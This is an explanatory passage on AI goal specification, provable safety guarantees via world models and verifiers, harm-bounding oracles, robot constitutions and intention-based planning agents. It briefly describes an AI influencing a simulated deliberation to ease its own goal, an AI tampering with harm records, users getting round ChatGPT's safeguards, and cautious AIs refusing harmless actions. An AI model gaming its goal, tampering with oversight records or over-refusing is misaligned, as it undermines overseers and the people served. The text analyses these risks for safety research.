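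Even if the formula finds the right file, the AI cannot calculate the answers exactly and has to reason about what the person would write. Demski describes a danger for goals that rely on imagined deliberation. Suppose the AI's goal is to do what an ideal society would decide after careful thought. That society might realize it is part of a thought experiment and simulate the real world, including the AI, to make a better decision. The deliberation that defines the AI's goal would then contain a copy of the AI. If the copy could influence the outcome, the AI could make its own goal easier to achieve. The same problem could arise in QACI if the imagined person, given enough time and computing power, runs a copy of the AI to help with the answer.

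When Orthogonal described the programme in 2023, it had a candidate goal but no AI that could take such a goal as input. It did not expect existing AI technology to become one, and said somebody would have to design a new kind of system. It put the plan's chance of success at under 50%, and perhaps under 10%.

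## Safety rules proved against a world model

Even when nobody can be sure that an AI has the right goal, people can look for evidence about what it will do. This evidence usually comes from tests, which find only the failures that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and proposes a method already used for some aircraft controllers. Engineers describe the machine and its surroundings mathematically, then prove that the machine stays within set limits.

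The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a numerical bound on the probability that it fails to.

### A robot that stops for a baby

Suppose the family's robot shares the kitchen with a crawling baby, and the family wants a guarantee that the robot will never run into anyone.

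| Part | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| World model | The robot drives at 0.5 metres per second. Its sensors detect everyone nearby. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then loses 1 metre per second of speed every second. A person may move in any direction at up to 0.5 metres per second. |
| Safety specification | ∀p ∀t ((Person(p) ∧ Touching(robot, p, t)) → Speed(robot, t) = 0) |
| Verifier | A program that checks a proof of the specification |

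In words, whenever the robot is touching a person, it is standing still. Its control program drives it only while nobody is within 0.6 metres, and brakes as soon as somebody comes closer.

The robot travels 0.1 metres while it reacts and 0.125 metres while it brakes, which takes 0.7 seconds in total. The baby can crawl at most 0.35 metres in that time. The gap between them closes by at most 0.575 metres, so the robot stops before they touch.

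This covers every path the baby could take, which no series of tests could do. The world model doesn't predict where the baby will go or assign probabilities to its movements. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people this way because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would probably be too complicated for anyone to understand.

What we have proved is a conditional. *If* the kitchen is as the model describes it, the robot will be standing still whenever it touches someone. A visiting five-year-old who runs at 2 metres per second could cover 1.4 metres while the robot stops. On a wet floor that halved the braking, even the baby would need a gap of 0.95 metres. The proof remains valid in both cases, but it is no longer about this kitchen. (STRIPS had the same limitation when it proved that Shakey's goal followed from a predicted model.)

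The predicate "Person" must also be connected to actual people. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications with an overall logical structure in which a neural network decides what some of the words apply to. If that network mistakes a baby under a blanket for a cushion, the robot will keep driving, and the checker will still accept the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that an AI took great effort to find, so people need to trust only the checker. They hope that AI systems will do most of the proving. But the checker checks only whether the proof follows from the world model, not whether the model is right about facts such as whether the kitchen floor is wet.

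### Where the remaining risk lies

Suppose the verifier shows that a system fails with a probability of at most 0.000001 when its world model is adequate, and engineers think there is a probability of 0.01 that the model is inadequate. In the worst case, an inadequate model always leads to failure. The overall bound is then

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

Over 99.99% of this bound comes from doubt about the model. If the engineers improve the proof a thousandfold, the bound falls to 0.010000001, but if they halve their doubt about the model, it falls to 0.005001. The 0.01 is also harder to justify than the proof's figure, because it doesn't come from a theorem.

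The problem gets worse the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification according to the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001 and a step lasts a minute, this lower bound is 87% for a day and 36% for a week. The robot may well do better, since a wet floor is harmless when nobody is in the kitchen.

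Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars use monitors that detect when an assumption no longer holds and hand control to a simpler backup system. A household robot could measure how quickly it slows down and stop driving if the floor is too slippery. Such checks work for assumptions that a sensor can test before anyone gets hurt.

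### How much a model can leave out

The kitchen model contains no colours, prices or cats, and the proof doesn't depend on them. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model doesn't have to be "complete", because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a model should capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

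John McCarthy defended incomplete descriptions on logical grounds in *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories* (2000). Nobody can specify exactly which rock and ice belong to Mount Everest, but people definitely climbed it in 1953. A sentence can therefore have a definite truth value even if one of its terms has no exact boundary. Similarly, our proof doesn't depend on exactly where the kitchen ends and the hall begins, provided the robot brakes equally well in both.

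Dalrymple and colleagues limit what a safety model can leave out, however. It must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, allow for more than could really happen. In the kitchen, that could mean assuming that people move at up to 3 metres per second. The proof would then cover the five-year-old too, but the robot would have to stop whenever anyone came within about 2.3 metres, so it would hardly ever move in a small kitchen.

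It can also be hard to tell in advance what is relevant. The cat doesn't appear in the specification, but if it knocks a bottle of oil off the table, the robot's brakes will no longer work as the model assumes. We can leave the cat out only if the model already allows for a slippery floor.

### The world model inside a capable agent

People can write a model of a small kitchen but would struggle to write one of a whole city. The AI itself might provide that model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

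Suppose a cup on a sloping draining board has a 0.3 chance of sliding each time the robot puts it down. To achieve the goal we give it, the robot must flash either a green or a red light and then put the cup down ten times. It succeeds if it flashed green and the cup slides at most k times, or if it flashed red and the cup slides more than k times.

| k | Chance of success after green | Chance of success after red | Better choice |
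|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

A capable robot switches from red to green when k reaches 3. An observer can infer from this, without watching the cup or examining the robot's memory, that the cup slides about three times in ten.

The theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state, and P̂ the estimate that the observer recovers. If the agent can handle goals with up to n stages, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, then

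|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of one half, and at most 0.0047 for an event with a probability of 0.001. The second bound is smaller, but it is nearly five times the event's probability, so the observer might conclude that the event never happens, or that it is more than five times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events. Many accidents are rare events, so a model recovered in this way could be least reliable about the events that matter most for a safety proof.

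The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent observes everything and never chooses at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A kitchen with glass cups doesn't meet this last condition, because nobody can turn the fragments of a broken cup back into a cup. Nor does any environment where someone can be permanently injured.

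*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that choose partly at random, δ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required. But the proofs still assume a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other.

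Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's condition on δ. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next moment. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is perfect at such goals whatever the environment's probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. For longer goals, the theorem limits what Brooks's approach can achieve. A robot can do without a stored list of facts, but if it is general enough, its behaviour will still contain the information. As with the probes of the orbit network, finding the information doesn't show that the robot *uses* it.

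Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract such models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' safety. To do this, we first have to describe the states in which we are interested. In the example we asked about a cup sliding, and the method doesn't tell us which states to ask about. (An agent whose ontology has changed may no longer describe the world in our terms either.)

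### Models of what an agent can do

Most agents use only a small part of what they could know. An *affordance* is a possibility for action that a situation offers a particular agent. A block with nothing on top affords lifting to a robot whose gripper is next to it, but not to one on the other side of the room. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind group that includes Richens, proves a version of the theorem for partial world models. An agent that reliably completes long tasks using the actions available to it must encode accurate predictions about the results of those actions, but need not encode anything about other actions.

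A partial model makes planning much faster. A four-step task with 40 possible actions at each step has 40⁴ = 2,560,000 possible sequences. If only five actions are worth considering at each step, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences to consider.

Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action. The full model predicted the results of any action, while the partial model first listed the actions that the situation afforded. With three blocks and a budget of four simulated searches, the system never found a way to earn a reward using the full model. Using the partial model, it needed 2.75 searches on average and completed the task in five steps, or two steps when a program supplied the correct affordances. The results are averages of only four runs, and the language model's lists of affordances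 were imperfect.

Like STRIPS, such a planner considers only the actions on its list, so wrong affordances can make planning fail completely. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore propose giving the excluded actions a small probability, which keeps most of the speedup.

A partial model of this kind can omit whatever doesn't help the robot reach its goal, so it leaves out things that matter for safety. A robot can plan how to put a cup in the cupboard without predicting whether its elbow will hit the baby, but the family's proof needs that prediction. A model used to prove safety must include anything that could lead to harm, even if it is irrelevant to the robot's goal.

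### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

The kitchen specification used touching and speed as substitutes for harm because they are easier to define. But a robot that stands still with a pan of boiling water at the baby's height satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to such substitutes.

They also call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about whether somebody has been harmed in borderline cases. McCarthy's point about Everest helps to some extent. He remarked that swatting a mosquito harms it, although we have no sharp notion of harm to a mosquito. Some cases of harm to people are also clear without a definition, and a specification could rule those out and leave borderline cases to human judgement. A verifier would still need a way to decide which cases are clear.

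In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) represent harm as a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, without defining what counts as harm. They suppose that the AI has several theories about the world, each of which gives a probability for H = 1. The AI uses its observations to calculate how probable each theory is. Since nobody knows which theory is true, Bengio and colleagues look for a bound on the probability of harm that the true theory gives.

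Suppose the robot is about to carry a bowl of hot soup past a sofa with a lumpy blanket on it.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| There are cushions under the blanket | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The cat is under the blanket | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| A child is hiding under the blanket | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The probability-weighted average chance of harm is 0.0257. If the family accepts risks up to 0.03, a robot that relies on this average will go ahead, even though the true risk is 0.40 if a child is there.

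Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest chance of harm given by any sufficiently plausible theory. They keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.1, the theory about the child is excluded, because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1, and the robot's estimate of the chance of harm is 0.02. With α = 0.04, the theory is kept and the estimate is 0.40, so the robot must find another route.

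They prove that the estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, at every moment, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (the probability that the AI gave the true theory at the start)

If the AI started by giving the true theory a probability of 0.2, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below 0.002. The AI then has to take many unlikely theories seriously, so it will refuse many harmless actions. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't among those the AI considers, though an AI that considers many theories is more likely to include it.

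Caution reduced earnings in a simulation of a slot machine with ten levers, which exploded and ended the game if a payout was too high. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a low α prevented most explosions by forbidding almost every lever, so the player earned little, while a high α allowed more play and led to frequent explosions. Even a safeguard given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was a risk of 0.1 per turn, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

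The method also needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave open where the data would come from. If people or sensors record when harm occurs, a theory about *recorded* harm fits the records as well as the intended theory about harm, much as with the diamond's owner and her camera. They don't expect data to favour the intended theory, but with a low enough α the AI will very probably keep considering both. If the intended theory counts interfering with the records as harmful, the AI then has a reason not to interfere even once, before the two theories have ever made different predictions. This approach is elegant, but it requires the intended theory to be in the AI's list from the start.

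### Written rules applied to a scene

Robots already use rules about harm that nobody has formalised. A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that a language model applies to a proposed action. Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, announced in January 2024, used one to screen the tasks that a model suggested for a group of robots.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) to measure how well this works. They used generative models to turn real images and hospital injury reports into situations that a robot should avoid. A model judged whether an action was desirable, and the researchers compared its answers with people's. They also had a model write constitutions from such cases and amend its rules to make finer distinctions. The best generated constitution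 reached 84.3% agreement with people's answers, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution.

So written rules help, and rules a model has refined against many cases can work better than those people write. But even in the best result, about one judgement in six differs from people's. The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations and a wrong judgement may not lead to an injury, so this isn't an accident rate, but it does show how far this approach is from a bound like 0.000001. On the 0-to-7 scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for specifications, rules in ordinary language interpreted by an opaque AI system are at level 2.

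### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the strongest hopes for safety proofs are unrealistic. A proof is about symbols, so in his view it can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of a physical system. Many of the dangers people most want to rule out depend on biology or human society, where good enough models don't exist. Even a perfect theory would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can collect for a human body, let alone a city.

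Dalrymple and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They note that we could not tell from perfect physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They reply to the general objection that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is right in principle, but it helps only with uncertainty the modellers know about. The family that forgot about wet floors would not have included uncertainty about them.

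They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, accurate world models are possible too. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this some support. But a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works, so an AI could know enough to do harm even if nobody knew enough to prove it safe.

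Their last reply is the most convincing. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and people who build a world model at least write theirs down where others can examine them. This is a good reason to build world models, even for someone who agrees with Dickson about how much a proof can achieve.

The objection matters less when the specification is mostly about the machine itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could try to prove that such a machine refuses every sequence on a list, and this proof would mostly concern its software. But they would need a model of the human body to prove that everything the machine makes is harmless.

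### From power grids to software

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Britain's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. Its original plan was to use advanced AI in areas such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. Success there was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals against a model.

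In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved the £18 million for the cancelled work to mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where eight projects now share £22 million.

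Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI systems produce software and hardware with proofs of correctness. It still hopes to extend its tools to power grids and medical devices, but it is due to end in 2027.

The agency gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, so it is not conceding that Dickson was right. Software is nevertheless the easier case, because code determines most of what a program does, and engineers can inspect all of that code. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified software into real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Even for software, the proofs depend on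 a model of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines that ran them.

If AI systems take over the proving, people will have less to check, but what remains will matter more. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For the family's robot, such a tool might prompt people to check what happens when the floor is wet.

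## Keeping to a plan: the Little Nell problem and the Tileworld experiments

The robot in the kitchen proof only has to brake when somebody comes near, so it never needs to remember what it was doing. But most tasks take several steps, and an agent has to keep its plan while it carries them out. In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott showed that a simple logical agent can lose its plan before it has moved. His example, in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, comes from melodrama. Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks and a train is coming. Dudley Doright has just found out and has enough time to reach her and untie her.

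### A plan that removes its own reason

Suppose Dudley is a program with a world model, a planner and a *consistency maintainer*, which deletes any sentence that has been contradicted or has lost its justification. Shakey's world model had a similar device.

| What the world model contains | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| "Nell is going to be mashed" | makes a plan to rescue her and adds it to the model |
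| the plan, and its predicted result that Nell will be safe | deletes "Nell is going to be mashed", which is no longer true |
| the plan, with nothing to justify it | deletes the plan |
| no plan, and so no prediction that Nell will be safe | restores "Nell is going to be mashed" and starts again |

The outcome depends on the program. McDermott thought it might loop forever, or wrongly conclude that Nell is safe even if Dudley does nothing. He blamed the logic rather than the programming, and held that no program based on this logic could do the right thing. The logic described the world as a series of situations linked by actions, and let a program withdraw a conclusion when new information contradicted it.

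The reasoning fails at the first sentence. "Nell is going to be mashed" looks like a plain statement about the future, but it is a forecast of what will happen if Dudley doesn't step in. In the notation that Moore used for the safe, there are two forecasts:

Res(Do(Dudley, wait), Mashed(nell))

Res(Do(Dudley, rescue), Safe(nell))

Both remain true after Dudley decides what to do. The difference between them is his reason for the rescue, so adopting the plan doesn't remove that reason.

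Dudley may still want to use the plain forecast that Nell will be safe, for example to book a table for two that evening. That forecast holds only while he keeps his intention to rescue her, and his world model has to record that dependence. If the model lists her safety as a fact like any other, he could reasonably conclude that she doesn't need rescuing.

STRIPS avoided the problem because people supplied its goals and because it kept its predicted models separate from its model of the present. The problem arises for agents that form goals from their own forecasts. Researchers were still working on it more than thirty years later, when Thomason (2016) proposed a solution in *The Little Nell Problem* and wrote that the story revealed unexpected complexities in how a planning agent's beliefs and intentions interact.

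An agent can preserve the reason by storing it with the plan. Stone (2001), in *Representing Communicative Intentions in Collaborative Conversational Agents*, treats a plan as an argument that certain actions will lead to a good outcome, and an intention as a plan to which the agent is committed. His example is a hungry agent that knows there is food in the refrigerator but not what food. It plans to look inside and then eat whatever it finds, much as John planned to read the paper and then dial the number on it. Before each step, the agent checks the beliefs that the argument relies on. If one turns out to be false, the agent can use the argument to find which part of the plan needs repair.

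### What intentions do

Most of this research uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. Bratman was interested in agents like us, who have limited time to think and need to coordinate with other people. A person's desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with their other desires, but Bratman writes that once he *intends* to play, "the matter is settled", and he normally stops weighing the pros and cons (quoted in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013).

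An intention that settles what to do also affects later thinking. It gives the agent problems to solve by means-end reasoning, the search for ways to achieve an end. Once Dudley intends to free Nell, he has to work out how to reach her and whether he needs a knife. The intention also rules out options that conflict with it. He doesn't consider an invitation to lunch in the next town, because he couldn't accept it and still reach the tracks. The intention also leads him to check whether his actions have worked and to try again if the first knot doesn't come loose.

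Filtering saves thought, but it can make an agent miss something better. A design that Bratman helped to develop for artificial agents therefore included an override that let an option through the filter if it looked important enough. People usually keep an intention out of habit, without deciding to. Bratman defended stable intentions by arguing that we can judge such habits by their general results. He restricted this argument so that it would not justify "rule-worship", which means following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

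People do seem to commit themselves in this way. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had participants steer through a series of two-dimensional games with two equally attractive destinations. They kept heading for one destination in ways that a simulated agent driven only by desires did not. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review such behaviour in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* and suggest that it saves mental effort, protects decisions from interference, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward. The first two benefits are close to Bratman's reasons and apply equally to a machine.

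### A persistent goal, clause by clause

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expresses this account in logic. Its central idea is a *persistent goal*, which an agent keeps until it has a suitable reason to drop it. Suppose x is the agent, p is what it wants to bring about, and q is its reason for wanting p. For Dudley, p could be "Nell is off the tracks" and q could be "a train is coming".

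| Clause | Meaning | Dudley |
|---|---|---|
| BEL(x, ¬p) | x believes that p is false now | He believes that Nell is still on the tracks |
| GOAL(x, LATER p) | x has the goal that p become true later | He wants her off them |
| x keeps this goal until BEL(x, p) | x believes that p has come about | He sees her standing beside the line |
| or until BEL(x, □¬p) | x believes that p will never be true | He believes that nobody can free her before the train arrives |
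| or until BEL(x, ¬q) | x believes that the reason no longer holds | He hears that the railway has cancelled the train |

An intention to *do* something is then a persistent goal of having done it, where the agent believed just beforehand that it was about to do it.

This definition gives Dudley no reason to drop his goal when he predicts that Nell will be off the tracks later, because the third row requires him to believe that she is off them *now*.

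The household cup rule names its own time, nine o'clock, so the sentence has the same truth value all day. At eight o'clock, a robot that expects to clear the floor already believes the sentence is true. If its persistent goal is that sentence, the first clause fails and the robot has nothing left to pursue, which is Dudley's original mistake. The goal should describe a state that has not yet come about, such as "it is nine o'clock and the floor is clear", which the robot does not believe at eight.

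The clauses for dropping a goal also depend on what the agent believes rather than on the facts. If Dudley's watch is fast, he may give up on Nell while there is still time to save her. The definition doesn't require him to check his watch first.

A different objection concerns side effects. A patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled expects the drilling to hurt, but he doesn't intend the pain. Cohen and Levesque represent an agent's goals by the possible worlds it has chosen, which must be among those it believes possible. In every world the patient believes possible where he gets his filling, the drilling hurts. So all the worlds he has chosen contain pain, and pain counts as one of his goals in their logic.

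In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, published in the same year, Cohen and Levesque argue that agents can nevertheless avoid intending the side effects they foresee. The pain need not be a *persistent* goal. If the patient hears about an anaesthetic, he stops expecting pain, and pain is no longer in the worlds he has chosen. He has dropped the goal without believing that the pain has happened, that it could never happen, or that he no longer has a reason for his visit. But this reply doesn't cover a patient who remains sure that he will feel pain until the drill touches his tooth. He keeps the goal until he believes that he has achieved it, so by the definition he was committed to it.

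Bratman's account gives a better answer. If the drilling turned out to be painless, the patient wouldn't ask the dentist to try again. The same distinction matters for a robot that repeats failed actions. It may expect plates to clatter when it puts them away, but it shouldn't bang two together if they land quietly.

### Three kinds of commitment at a locked door

Programs based on these ideas are called *belief-desire-intention* agents, or BDI agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the agent's information, desires as its motivation and intentions as the outcome of its deliberation. A typical program repeats these steps:

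1. Take in new observations and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the intentions.
3. If so, list the options, choose among them, and make a new plan if the old one no longer works.
4. Carry out the next action of the plan.

Rao and Georgeff also distinguished three commitment strategies. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved what it intended. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent can drop the intention for either of these reasons or because it no longer has the goal.

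An example from *An Architecture for Intentional Agents* (Blount, 2013) shows the differences. Four rooms are in a row. Bob's boss has asked him to meet his colleague John, who is in the last room. Bob reaches the third room, tries to go through the door, and finds it locked. What he does next depends on what else he comes to believe. The table adds some possibilities to Blount's story.

| What Bob comes to believe | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
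|---|---|---|---|
| He can unlock the door | unlocks it and goes in | unlocks it and goes in | unlocks it and goes in |
| Nobody can open it, and he will never be able to meet John | keeps trying the door | gives up | gives up |
| He can unlock it, but his boss has withdrawn the request | unlocks it and goes in | unlocks it and goes in | gives up |
| John has come out and is standing beside him | stops | stops | stops |

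Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is close to open-minded commitment, or to single-minded commitment if the clause about q is removed. Blind commitment seems foolish in the second row, but it protects an agent that tends to give up too early. Open-minded commitment is the most reasonable of the three for a household robot because the family can cancel an order, but it gives the least protection if the agent's goals change for a bad reason.

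The locked door blocks Bob's plan but not his goal. An agent can recognize this only if it stores the plan and the goal separately and records how they are connected. Hunsberger and Ortiz give the example of someone who intends to get a car by renting one. If renting proves impossible, that person still intends to get a car and looks for another way, such as borrowing one. If the program had stored only "go through the door", a single-minded Bob would drop that intention in the third room and have no reason to look for the key. In Blount's version, Bob works out that John must have locked the door behind him, keeps the goal of meeting John, and makes a new plan that begins with unlocking the door.

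All three strategies specify which beliefs should end an intention, but not how often the agent should check for them. Step 2 of the program hides this question. Checking takes time, and the world may change in the meantime.

### Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for measuring this trade-off and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves about a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. The experimenter controls how fast this happens and how the agent reasons. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

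In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that commitment to a plan could be useful, and later researchers repeated and extended the experiments.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran one such series on a grid with a side of 20 squares. The agent scored 10 points for each hole it reached and did not have to carry a tile. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 time-steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 time-steps. They ran each setting 25 times, for 15,000 time-steps per run. They measured the agent's *effectiveness*, which is its score divided by the highest possible score.

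They varied *dynamism*, the number of time-steps the world goes through for each of the agent's, from 1 to 80. At a dynamism of 28, a hole lasts for only about 9 to 34 of the agent's steps. They also varied the *planning cost*, the number of steps the agent needs to make a plan, which was 0, 1, 2 or 4.

Planning time matters a lot for a cautious agent, because the agent makes a new plan before every move. Suppose a hole is ten moves away and planning takes four steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 steps. The cautious agent needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 steps, by which time the hole has gone if the dynamism is 28. In the experiments, the cautious agent's performance suffered most when planning took longer.

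When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. We would expect the cautious agent to do better in fast-changing worlds, since a bold agent keeps walking towards a hole that has vanished. The bold agent's lead in slower worlds is harder to explain. Schut and Wooldridge say it is natural to stick to a plan when little is likely to change, but that explains only why sticking to it does no harm, not why it should do better than reconsidering when planning takes no time.

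They also built an adaptive agent that decided at each step whether to reconsider. It compared the distance to its chosen hole with a simple estimate of how close a better one might be:

reconsider if distance to the chosen hole > (average distance to a square) / (expected number of new holes)

If the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects that two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, the right-hand side is 5. The agent then reconsiders if its hole is six squares away and carries on if it is four squares away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. However, the experimenters told it how often holes appeared, which a household robot would not know.

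In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a richer Tileworld. The agent could carry several tiles and earned more for matching their shapes to the holes. It also built stockpiles and had to refuel. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks.

More committed agents tended to do better. The difference between the most and least committed was statistically significant at nine of the eleven rates of change, and clearest at a moderate rate of 20. In the slowest world, both agents had enough time to think, and scores varied a great deal. In the fastest, both failed at nearly everything. Pollack attributes the rise and fall of the committed agent's advantage to two effects of a faster world. Extra thinking wastes more of the available time, but a committed agent also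 misses more good opportunities.

Strong commitment never did significantly worse in Pollack's trials, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent did better in fast-changing worlds when planning took no time. These findings are compatible, because thinking took time in Pollack's world. They suggest that a designer should first find out how long the agent takes to plan, and then how quickly its surroundings change. Shakey planned slowly, so it made sense for it to keep a plan that still worked, but a robot that can replan in a few milliseconds has much less reason to commit strongly to its plan.

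### Intentions on physical robots

Holes on a grid only appear and disappear, but in an office other people move things around, and a robot may have to work out what they have done. Blount's Bob does this with a *theory of intentions*, a set of logical rules about the agent's own state of mind. The rules treat starting or stopping a plan as a "mental action", which changes what the agent intends but nothing in the room. They follow two principles. *Non-procrastination* means that the agent performs an intended action as soon as it can, and *persistence* means that it normally keeps an intention it hasn't yet fulfilled.

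Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, adapted these rules for robots and added a principle of *relevance*. Their robot considers the observations that bear on its current action or its goal. This lets it notice surprises it would miss by checking only its latest action, without the excessive computation of reasoning about everything in view after each step.

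The robot plans at two levels of detail. The coarse plan deals with rooms and whole objects, in steps such as "move to the library". For each step, the robot picks out the relevant parts of a finer description, such as the areas of floor it has to cross or the handle of a cup, and plans the detailed movements. Standard programs for recognising objects, navigating and grasping then carry out those movements, allowing for errors in the sensors and motors. Once an outcome is probable enough, the robot records it as certain and uses it in later planning.

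Gomez and colleagues compared the new system with a baseline planner that lacked the theory of intentions and monitored only the result of its current action. They ran about 800 pairs of simulated trials in each of five scenarios. In a typical case, the robot had to take two books to the library and was already holding the first. The time and step columns give the baseline's figures divided by those of the new system, so a number above 1 means the baseline needed more time or more steps.

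| What happens | Total time | Steps carried out | Baseline reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexpected | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Somebody has already taken the second book to the library | 3.06 | 3.61 | 100% |
| The second book is missing from the kitchen, where the robot expected it | 0.81 | 1.12 | 72% |
| The second book turns up in the kitchen instead of an office | 1.00 | 1.26 | 73% |
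| The first book disappears from the library after the robot has delivered it | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0% |

The system with intentions reached the goal in every trial, and the baseline reached it in 74% of trials across all the scenarios. (The plain average of the five percentages is 69%, so the scenarios must have had different weights.) In the last scenario the baseline finished quickly because it never noticed that it had failed. In the trials where it succeeded, the baseline took on average 1.23 times as long as the system with intentions, although it spent only half as much time planning. Reasoning about intentions therefore takes extra time when all goes well, but saves a lot of walking when somebody has already done part of the job.

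The baseline was weak, though. Shakey's triangle table, which covered the whole remaining plan, could have caught several of these surprises once the camera had recorded them. The simulation also left out errors in sensing and movement, and gave every action a fixed duration, such as 15 units for going to the next room. So the figures are good evidence for watching the whole goal instead of the latest action, but weaker evidence that a robot needs this particular theory to do it.

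Gomez and colleagues then ran about 50 trials on each of two physical robots. A Baxter moved objects around a tabletop with its arm, and a Turtlebot, a wheeled robot without an arm, asked a person to pick things up and put them down. Both robots achieved their goals with the full system, and the comparisons with the baseline resembled those in the simulation.

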